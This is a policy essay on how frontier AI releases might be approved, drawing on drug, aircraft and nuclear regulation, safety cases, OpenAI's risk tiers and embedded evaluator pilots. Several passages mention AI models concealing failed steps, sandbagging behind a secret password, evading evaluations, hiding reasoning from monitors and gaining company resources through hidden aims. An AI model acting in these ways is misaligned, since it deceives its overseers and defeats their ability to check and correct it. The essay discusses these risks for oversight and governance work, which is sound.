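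Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality. In 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, largely because its writers assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

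*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the objections apply mainly to the way AI researchers have used safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers are supposed to develop a case from the start of a project and maintain it until the system is retired. But most AI safety cases deal mainly with the decision to deploy. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because test aircraft didn't crash. For a language model, those decisions might include what to leave out of the training data, or whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

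They also found that one published AI example gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no explanation of why that evidence was sufficient. A reviewer needs that explanation to challenge the company's conclusion.

Clymer and colleagues suggested turning successful safety-case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues object, in their most debatable point, that safety cases are valuable because they adapt to each system and setting. They are right that a rule written for one model may not suit the next. But if every case is written without reference to earlier ones, a reviewer can't easily show that a new argument is weaker than the one her company accepted last year. A published file of accepted and rejected arguments would let her compare them without forcing every developer to use the same argument.

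### The European code and OpenAI's risk tiers

The European Union requires companies to have criteria but lets them choose most of the content. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, though companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic (large-scale) risks are acceptable.

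To decide whether a model's risk is acceptable, the company normally defines tiers of risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The company has to explain and justify how it uses the tiers to reach a decision, and include a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company has to add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. It also sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, but doesn't have to wait for the office's approval.

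Having each company write its own tiers in advance is a sensible compromise for a field that can't agree on limits. It makes it harder for a company to invent a lenient tier in the week of a launch, and regulators can ask why its tiers are looser than a competitor's. But the company still decides how much risk is acceptable, which is the decision a reviewer most needs someone else to make.

OpenAI applies the code through its *Frontier Governance Framework*. For hacking, a model reaches the second of three tiers if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Good test results count only as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which may do more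 for safety than the wording of the tiers.

The tiers are least developed where OpenAI has recently needed them most. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, and prefers to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Its tiers for loss of human control, which covers deception and unauthorised action, remain "exploratory" except for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported failings fall under loss of human control.

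A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier when it can reliably escape detection by a variety of evaluation methods. From that point, a reassuring test result could mean that the model is safe or that it is good at hiding, so the company would have to depend more on other evidence, such as how it trained the model and what researchers can see of the model's internal workings.

OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This requirement is valuable. If Boeing had written that its analysis of MCAS would not hold when pilots took ten seconds to respond, someone might have asked about the test pilot who had taken that long.

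### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on thresholds instead of each writing its own. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and ways to report incidents. The company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), then argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

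Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. If the model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower is better for both.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, built on the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) surpasses people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than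 people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the company, which would have to stop if it couldn't show that its safeguards were sufficient. It also applies before a launch meeting, when the company has less money and publicity at stake. It addresses the fear that a cautious company will fall behind, too. OpenAI said its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

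But the proposal leaves the thresholds open. Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or suggest a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh for a proposal a few days old, but the text as written would stop nothing today.

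Perplexity also has weaknesses as a measure. It depends on the text, so companies would have to use the same passages and keep them out of their training data. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own figures and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to do things like write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are when they reach customers.

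A day later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, presented evidence that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to supervise by reading it. This partly supports OpenAI's choice, because a limit on perplexity would also restrain the growth of hidden reasoning. It is also a reason not to treat perplexity as a score to improve. draganover wants every leading company to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in its own models, which would help reviewers set the first threshold from data.

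### What a veto needs while the criteria are incomplete

Until companies or governments agree on thresholds, a reviewer needs other protections. The most important is that the model stays unreleased until she approves it.

The person holding the veto should give written reasons for every decision, naming the hazard, the evidence and what would change the decision. "The model concealed a failed step in 14 of 200 accounting tasks, and I would approve it for uses where a person checks each step" gives the company something to answer, whereas "I don't trust this model" does not. Approvals need reasons too, because otherwise only refusals would leave a record for critics to attack.

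The company also needs protection from a reviewer who never decides. She might have 30 days after she receives complete evidence, with one extension if she explains in writing what she still needs to know. If she misses the deadline, the model should remain unreleased, unlike a new drug under the 1938 law, which could go on sale automatically. An outside panel could then take over the case and publish the reason for the delay.

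Finally, each refusal on unlisted grounds should lead to a better standard. After the accounting case, the company and independent experts might have three months to agree on a test for concealed failures and a limit. They should apply it only to models tested afterwards, so that nobody can adjust it to fit existing results, as the FDA did with Aduhelm. European regulators, for example, added limits for NDMA after a failure. If the experts can't agree on a limit, the next reviewer will still have to use judgment, but she can cite the earlier refusal and its reasons.

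## Where the approval model fits frontier AI and where it does not

Even if everyone agreed on the standard an AI model must meet, a regulator would still need to know which products to examine, who makes them and whether the tests really took place before it could approve models the way the FDA approves drugs. The FDA usually knows these things because of arrangements that developed around the drug industry over most of a century.

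People with influence over AI policy disagree about whether to copy the FDA. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering whether to make developers prove advanced models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff played down his remark. In July, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing AI adviser, had ruled out formal licensing.

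### What drug approval depends on

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that let approval regulation work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the companies that make it. Tests can find and measure the likely harms. The regulator also tends to notice if a company skips a test or sells without permission.

A drug is a molecule that stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy. Toxicologists know that new drugs often injure the liver, and they can use data from large numbers of patients to estimate how often. A company can't easily hide a trial, because hospitals and outside scientists take part. It would also struggle to sell an unapproved medicine widely, since insurers generally pay only for recognised products.

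An AI model is much harder to define as a single product. A customer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, or connect it to software that lets it plan and use tools. Either step can make the model more dangerous than the version the regulator reviewed. If every change counted as a new product, the regulator would get more applications than it could handle, but if no change did, the approval would soon describe something that nobody uses. The FDA can also pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas reports about a heavily modified model may be poor evidence about the original.

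There is also no reliable way to decide which models need approval. Many proposals use the computing power used in training as the test. Brundage and colleagues point out that this has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities, because developers now get more of the improvement from reinforcement learning and from extra computing power while the model runs. Better methods also let small models catch up. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and two years later a model with 7 billion outperformed it on a common test of knowledge.

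Carpenter and Ezell's second problem is deep uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. With AI, people may not even be able to complete the list. Financial regulators made a similar mistake before the 2008 crisis, when they tested whether institutions could survive a downturn but didn't imagine a bad enough fall in house prices. Testers who attack an AI model to find its faults can likewise only try the attacks they think of. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world doesn't justify the strictest possible rule.

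The third problem is that the harm can spread across borders. A bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it, in countries that approved it, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic could kill people in a country that had refused to approve it.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few companies may be able to do it, and the owners of large data centres can see it happening. Better tests could make the dangers easier to measure. Governments could also begin with lighter rules, such as mandatory reports, and learn from them. American drug law developed this way. The 1906 act let the government take action against drugs already on sale, and the veto came only in 1938.

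Two of these conditions look more favorable than they did when Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024. The leading developers are still few and well known, and they publish safety policies and test results that a regulator could require in a standard form. The most serious dangers are still hard to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this weakens their gradual approach, because a country may not recover from the kind of disaster it would learn most from.

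### A licence to train and a licence to release

In *Certified Safe*, Cole Salvador adapts the FAA's procedure for certifying aircraft designs. A new federal agency would oversee any model that its developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A board of officials and independent experts would make the main decisions.

| Stage | What the company provides | What the agency decides |
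|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of the computing power it will use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, predicted abilities, safety measures and data-centre security | Whether training may start |
| Training | Test results from unfinished versions, and a plan for the final experiments | What the finished model must show, and whether to pause training |
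| Final testing | Experimental results, with an argument for each requirement | Whether the company may deploy the model, and in what settings |
| After release | Reports of incidents and further tests | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate |

The most original part of the plan is that the company predicts, before training, how well the model will perform at several points during the run. If a model already matches the best in the world after a third of its training, the agency can pause the run until the company improves its security. The company has a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too little risks a pause and predicting too much means paying for security it doesn't need.

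The agency would get full access to the finished model. It would repeat a sample of the company's experiments and could keep the choice of sample secret.

Salvador grades 12 difficulties with the approval model and calls five "deep", meaning that approval won't work without a lot more research. Two concern acceptance criteria: writing a complete list of requirements, and finding experiments that can prove a model meets each one. The FAA drew on decades of experience of how aircraft fail to write its thousands of detailed conditions for large aircraft. *Certified Safe* gives an AI regulator a workable procedure but can't supply equivalent rules.

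### Approval as a way to get information

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug approval is also useful because it produces information about medicines. Before the FDA had power over the market, companies and doctors often knew little about how a medicine worked. Companies did the research because they needed it to get approval, and the FDA passed much of what it learned on to doctors and researchers. The institute calls this a lesson in designing regulation for "information production, rather than just product safety".

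AI companies also have information about their products that nobody else has, and commercial reasons not to share it. The institute wants them to document their training data and report harmful incidents. It also wants evidence that a product works for its intended purpose, since a regulator can't judge whether a risk is worth taking without knowing about the benefit.

A government could demand all this without a veto, by fining companies that don't report. But the FDA's experience suggests that companies work much harder for an approval they don't have yet. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the follow-up research that companies had promised on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, with the drugs already on sale, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

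This argument for approval holds even if the criteria are imperfect, because a regulator that rarely refused a model could still insist on seeing the evidence before launch. The risk is that the public would take approval as proof of safety when it meant only that the company had handed in the right documents.

### A product with no single use

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, such as lowering blood pressure, so it can check whether the drug works for that use. A model that writes poems, software and legal letters has no single use to check. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval fits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. A hospital program that reads X-rays, for example, has one job, and a regulator can compare its performance with a radiologist's.

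The FDA already regulates such programs as medical devices and is now considering how to regulate generative AI. Its 2026 discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong answer would do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, doctors and companies sent hundreds of comments. Meanwhile, the agency seems to be loosening its control of such products. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal policy of letting medical AI reach patients first and prove its safety later.

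Reviewing only specific applications of AI would miss some of the worst dangers, though. Someone who uses a general model to plan a cyberattack won't submit the plan to a regulator, so somebody has to examine the model itself before criminals can use it. A sensible division would have one body review the most powerful models only for a few catastrophic hazards, while the FDA and other specialist regulators judged applications such as software that reads X-rays.

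### Updates after release

A drug company rarely changes a molecule after approval, but AI developers often update their models. If each update needed a new approval, even an urgent safety fix might have to wait.

The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. In 2022, Congress gave it express authority to approve predetermined change control plans. In each plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what new risks they might create. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

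Suppose a program detects bleeding in brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided the new version finds at least 90 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If it finds only 88 percent, hospitals keep the old version. If the manufacturer wants the program to detect tumours too, it has to apply again, because that is a new use.

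The approach is stricter than the NRC's section 50.59 in one way, because the regulator agrees to the particular kinds of change in advance. But it relies on the manufacturer knowing what a change will affect. A developer that trains a general model to write better software may also make it better at breaking into computers, and the developer can't list every ability that might improve.

A plan for a general model would therefore have to be narrower. It might allow stricter filters and corrections of known faults, and require the same tests for dangerous abilities after each change. The company would have to go back to the regulator for more reinforcement learning or access to new tools. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar process for urgent repairs, in which the company would notify the agency and repeat some of the tests while the model stayed in use.

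### Weights that anyone can download

Nobody can recall published weights, so a regulator that wrongly approved their release could do very little about it. Even a rejected model is a hazard, as Carpenter and Ezell note. Thieves may badly want to steal it, whereas a failed drug is usually of no interest to them.

*Certified Safe* proposes separate requirements for releasing a model for download. Anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it, so testers would first try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, then measure what it could do.

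Supporters of open models reasonably reply that university researchers find faults in published models that a company might miss or conceal, and that a small laboratory can't afford a long approval process.

A regulator could meet some of these concerns by exempting less capable models and approving the others in steps. A company might first offer a model only on its own servers, then publish the weights after six months without a serious incident. Researchers would have to wait for the weights, but people would find many of the faults while the company could still correct them.

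### Harm before the launch

AI companies use their best models internally before anyone else can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use these models to speed up AI research, which gives them a reason to keep their best systems to themselves. They also fear that a model with hidden aims could do this research and gain access to more and more of the company's resources. Approval at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that, and would never happen if the company didn't sell the model.

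Aircraft manufacturers, like drug companies, need clearance before they test a product. To test-fly a new design in the United States, they need an experimental certificate from the FAA and must fly over open water or thinly populated land. The FAA also licenses rocket launches. *Certified Safe* cites its rule that expected casualties can't exceed 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty per 10,000 launches.

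The rules for dangerous germs apply to laboratory work itself. An American laboratory must register with the government before keeping anthrax or Ebola, and the FBI screens the people who handle them. Some experiments need separate approval, such as those that would make one of these germs resistant to a drug doctors rely on.

Pesticide makers generally need a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency for field trials of more than 10 acres, but can run many smaller trials without one. In 2020, the agency gave the biotechnology company Oxitec a permit to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Florida. The insects would have been hard to recall, like a published AI model.

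AI companies can object that internal use isn't a single event like a test flight. A laboratory may produce hundreds of versions of a model, and engineers may start using one within hours. If each version needed a licence, research would become very slow. To avoid this, a regulator could follow the pesticide rule by leaving small experiments alone and requiring permission only above a certain level of ability or access. It could also issue one permit for a programme of work instead of one for each version, and specify which staff may use the models and whether the models can reach the internet.

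*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing such controls in stages. Companies would first tell the government about large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and perhaps eventually need approval. Some of this might not require new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that the word "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them.

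Enforcement is a bigger problem. A company can copy a model to other computers and let its engineers use it in secret. Salvador lists this as one of his five deep difficulties and recommends protecting employees who report it. He points out that a Volkswagen employee told American regulators about the cheating software in the company's cars, against supervisors' instructions.

### A regulator that knows less than the company

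An AI agency would struggle to hire people who understand the newest models as well as their developers do. A developer might also mislead the agency. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to seem weak unless the request contains a secret password, so officials could test a model thoroughly and still not see what it can do.

Drug and aircraft regulators also know less than the companies they regulate, and approval partly makes up for that by requiring the company to explain its product. An official who couldn't build a model can still notice that the company tested it only in English, but she needs access to the model itself and enough time to examine it.

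*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to put independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. It notes that the Pentagon also stations staff in weapons factories to watch the work. Examiners on site every day would hear about a new model long before the company applied for approval. But they also have to understand what they see, and the NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse did not.

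### Companies beyond the regulator's reach

If American companies have to wait for approval and foreign ones don't, the foreign ones may catch up. Salvador treats the effect on American leadership as another deep difficulty. A developer might also move its data centres to a country with weaker rules.

Drug regulation has survived the same pressure. A Swiss company needs FDA approval to sell its drugs in the United States, and the market is large enough to make seeking approval worthwhile. Europe used to require less evidence than the United States. It then raised its standards, though economists might have expected American standards to fall instead, and Carpenter and Ezell report that many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

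That precedent is only partly reassuring for AI. A country can refuse to let a foreign company sell a model to its citizens, but it can't stop a foreign criminal from using that model against them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common minimum standards matter far more for AI than for medicine.

How much a review sets back a country's own companies depends mainly on its length. A company with a six-month lead would lose a third of its market lead during a two-month review, but it would keep its research lead as long as its engineers could keep working on the next model.

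### The case against approval before release

Opponents of an FDA for AI base their case partly on the FDA's own record. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the agency first approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The essay cites expert estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Economists have also estimated that faster drug reviews in the 1990s saved far more years of life than were lost to unsafe drugs.

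Delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because the same model might help a chemist find a treatment, a doctor recognise a rare disease and a hospital repair its computer security. According to the essay, a drug also takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while a model is often out of date after 10 to 15 months. A six-month review could use up half of the model's useful life.

The largest companies would suffer least, because they can pay for lawyers and survive a delay. A start-up with one product and eight months of funding might not survive one. Over time there would be fewer developers, and the regulator would depend more on those that remained.

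Politicians might also use the power for their own ends. American broadcasters need government licences, and in September 1972 President Nixon privately predicted that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing the licences of its television stations. Some of his associates and supporters soon challenged the licences of its two stations in Florida. The stations kept them, but the paper's publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at well over $1 million. If a company's chatbot gave unwelcome answers about the President, a government that controlled AI launches could put similar pressure on the company by asking for more tests, without refusing approval.

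The essay also argues that approval would amount to unconstitutional censorship. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that an approval system's procedures would give developers enough legal protection.

Some of these objections would be much weaker if the system were better designed. The law could cover only the few most capable models, set a published standard, give officials 30 days to decide and let companies appeal to a court. Most start-ups would then never need to apply, companies would know what "proven safe" meant, and an official who kept asking for more tests would soon have to justify the requests to a judge.

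Other objections apply to any approval system. Even a 30-day review delays the release of a useful product. A company that needs the government's permission will always have a reason to please the government, and a court can't do much about a threat that an official makes over the telephone. No domestic law can control a model that foreigners have already published.

The objection about delay is weaker for AI than for drugs in one respect. A patient waiting for the first effective treatment has nothing else to take, but someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. The public loses only the new model's improvement over the old one during the delay. That improvement may be large if models are advancing quickly, but a review is also most likely to find something new after a large jump in ability.

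Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often a review would prevent a disaster. Suppose that holding back a model for 30 days costs the public $1 billion, and that the worst accident it could cause would cost $1 trillion. The review pays for itself if it has at least this chance of preventing the accident:

$1 billion / $1 trillion = 1 in 1,000

The chance is far lower for most software, and opponents of a general licensing system are right that it would do more harm than good. But nobody knows whether the chance is above or below that figure for a model that can attack well-defended computer systems without human help.

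## Which features could carry over and who could hold the veto

The table gives short answers to the six questions for each system.

| | Who decides? | Where does the power come from? | What is the criterion? | Who produces the evidence? | How can someone override the decision? | What happens after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners (US) | The FAA, or company staff it authorises | Statute, with delegation | Detailed rules, with limits on failure rates | Manufacturer | FAA managers can overrule specialists; the FAA can reverse a delegate | Repair orders and grounding |
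| Reactors (US) | NRC officials and commissioners | Statute | An itemised list before start-up; more judgment once the plant is running | Owner, with NRC inspections | Senior officials can decline to issue an order | Operating limits and shutdown orders |
| Drugs (US) | An FDA official | Statute | Trial results, then a judgment of benefit and risk | Company; the FDA can rerun the analysis | A senior official can decide against the reviewers | New warnings, more trials or withdrawal |
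| Medicine batches (EU) | A Qualified Person | EU and national law | The specification the regulator approved | Factory and its laboratories | Only another Qualified Person can certify instead | Recall |
| Frontier models, inside companies | Usually senior executives | Mostly company policy | Capability thresholds and judgment | Company, with some outside testing | Executives can reject advice; some boards can intervene | Restriction or withdrawal, unless the weights are public |
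| Frontier models, US government | Officials from several agencies | Executive order and export law | Unpublished | Developer supplies the model; officials test it | Unpublished | Export controls |

In all four older systems, the company produces most of the evidence and can't use or sell the product until someone with legal authority approves it. The systems differ widely in how exact their criteria for approval are. A batch of tablets has to meet a list of limits, while for a drug the company has to persuade an official that the drug does more good than harm.

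These systems also differ in who pays the signer. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites aviation as an industry that rejects manufacturers' own assurances, but it overlooks that regulators delegate some approvals to manufacturers' employees. Boeing pays the members of the unit that does this work, and drug companies pay most Qualified Persons.

Signers paid by the company seem to do better on narrow questions, such as whether an aircraft matches its approved design, than on predictions, such as how pilots would react to MCAS. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release is closer to a prediction.

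### Seven features

The feature most worth copying is the rule that nothing is released until a reviewer approves it, which in effect kept thalidomide off the American market. An AI company could build this rule into its software, so that its servers won't offer a model to customers without the reviewer's digital signature. The block would also have to cover internal use and the publication of weights. A company can do this without a law, but it can also remove the block when a rival launches a better model. Preventing that would take a statute or an agreement that outsiders can enforce.

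Recording overrides would take very few resources. The company would treat an override as invalid until the person making it had filed written reasons and sent a copy to someone outside management. The FDA's records let outsiders see who approved Elevidys and why, though they didn't stop the approval. A company can adopt this rule on its own, and a law could require it to send the record to a regulator as well.

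A named signatory would probably help less, since medicine offers little evidence on how much difference a name makes. AI also lacks a profession like the Qualified Person's. No licence qualifies anyone to sign for a frontier model, and no professional body can suspend a signatory for signing carelessly. A company could still name a signatory now, with a deputy to cover illness, but licensing or personal liability would need legislation.

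The undue pressure on Boeing's unit members is a good reason to protect whoever signs off on a launch. A company can give its reviewer a fixed term, let only independent directors dismiss her, and pay her without shares or bonuses that would grow in value with a launch. In January 2026, OpenAI published a revised policy that protects employees who raise concerns, including about AI safety, and includes a section against retaliation (OpenAI, 2026). California's SB 53 also protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

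But these rules mainly protect people who speak up. A reviewer who withholds her signature may have nothing to report, and her employer can claim it is replacing her because she is slow. Of the seven features, this one depends most on law, because a company that wants to remove its reviewer shouldn't be the one to decide whether it can.

Reviewers also need full access to the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a model also can't reveal risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. A chief executive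 can give an employee full access with one instruction, but outsiders need a contract or a law, as well as security rules that protect the company's secrets.

A change to the model should lead to a new review. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and that the conclusion lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. If a reviewer approved a model on the assumption that it couldn't send email, connecting it to email would end the approval. To avoid a review of every small update, the company needs a list of changes that trigger one, such as further reinforcement learning, new tools or weaker safeguards. The company can write this list without a law requiring it, but it will be tempted to keep the list short.

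The last feature is the power to withdraw a product. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers much more easily than a drug company can recall tablets from pharmacies. Noticing that something has gone wrong is harder. In medicine, only 9 percent of the AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for monitoring them after release, according to research cited by Williams and Scurrell. The developer should also keep the previous model available so that customers have something to fall back on. Companies can arrange all this themselves, but a government that wants to order a withdrawal on safety grounds needs a clearer law than export controls.

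### A company officer or a board committee

An officer inside the company can see nearly everything and answer a launch request the same day. But the company that wants the launch also controls her career, a weakness she shares with Boeing's unit members.

A board committee could reduce this weakness by appointing the officer, setting her pay and settling her disputes with the chief executive. American law uses a similar arrangement for company accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditors of listed companies.

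The arrangement works only if the directors are independent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the legal power to halt a release, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the company's restructuring. Part-time directors also depend heavily on managers for information.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

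Outside assessors could give directors another source of information. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, to supplement its own. On 16 November 2026 it announced that four organisations would work inside the company.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),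 Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but they are getting much less than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' raw chains of thought, selected tests and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

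Access to people is narrower still. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages can reveal safety concerns; at Boeing, some of the clearest doubts about MCAS were in internal emails.

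OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The reply is reasonable for a pilot, but researchers at Nightingale warned that the restrictions could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

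Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. That avoids the most obvious weakness of company-paid signers. But OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce also hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027, so it depends on OpenAI for access, much as an employee depends on a company for a salary.

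OpenAI's protocols for the four assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Goodfire's case shows why these matter. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire declined.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Apollo accepted a similar rule, but says OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything it learns only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. Both assessors can tell readers how these limits affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use,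 but less so for evidence that a model lies.

Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it finds a serious fault in one.

The rule on disputes is more promising. Transluce takes a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report. It can refuse a release, which none of the assessors can do, and it would no longer have to rely only on what managers tell it.

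Assessments also don't have to wait for a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release dates. Periodic assessments suit the dangers of companies using models internally, but a launch committee would still need evidence about the version it is asked to approve.

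### Graded audits

Brundage and colleagues want to turn assessments like these into regular audits, with four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence readers can place in the result. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, covers the whole company and requires more access to private information. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, which the NRC could not do when FirstEnergy gave it false information about Davis-Besse.

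Brundage and colleagues propose ways to limit the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay the people who sign off on their safety. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

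An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes can help. Industrial plants there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered. Emissions are also easier to measure than a model's honesty, and there may be too few qualified AI auditors to assign them at random.

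An audit can work almost like a veto if customers insist on it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing requirements, which would give a company that sells to the military a strong reason to wait for a good result. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards.

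### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The largest American AI companies are planning an industry body that would certify auditors without government oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027.

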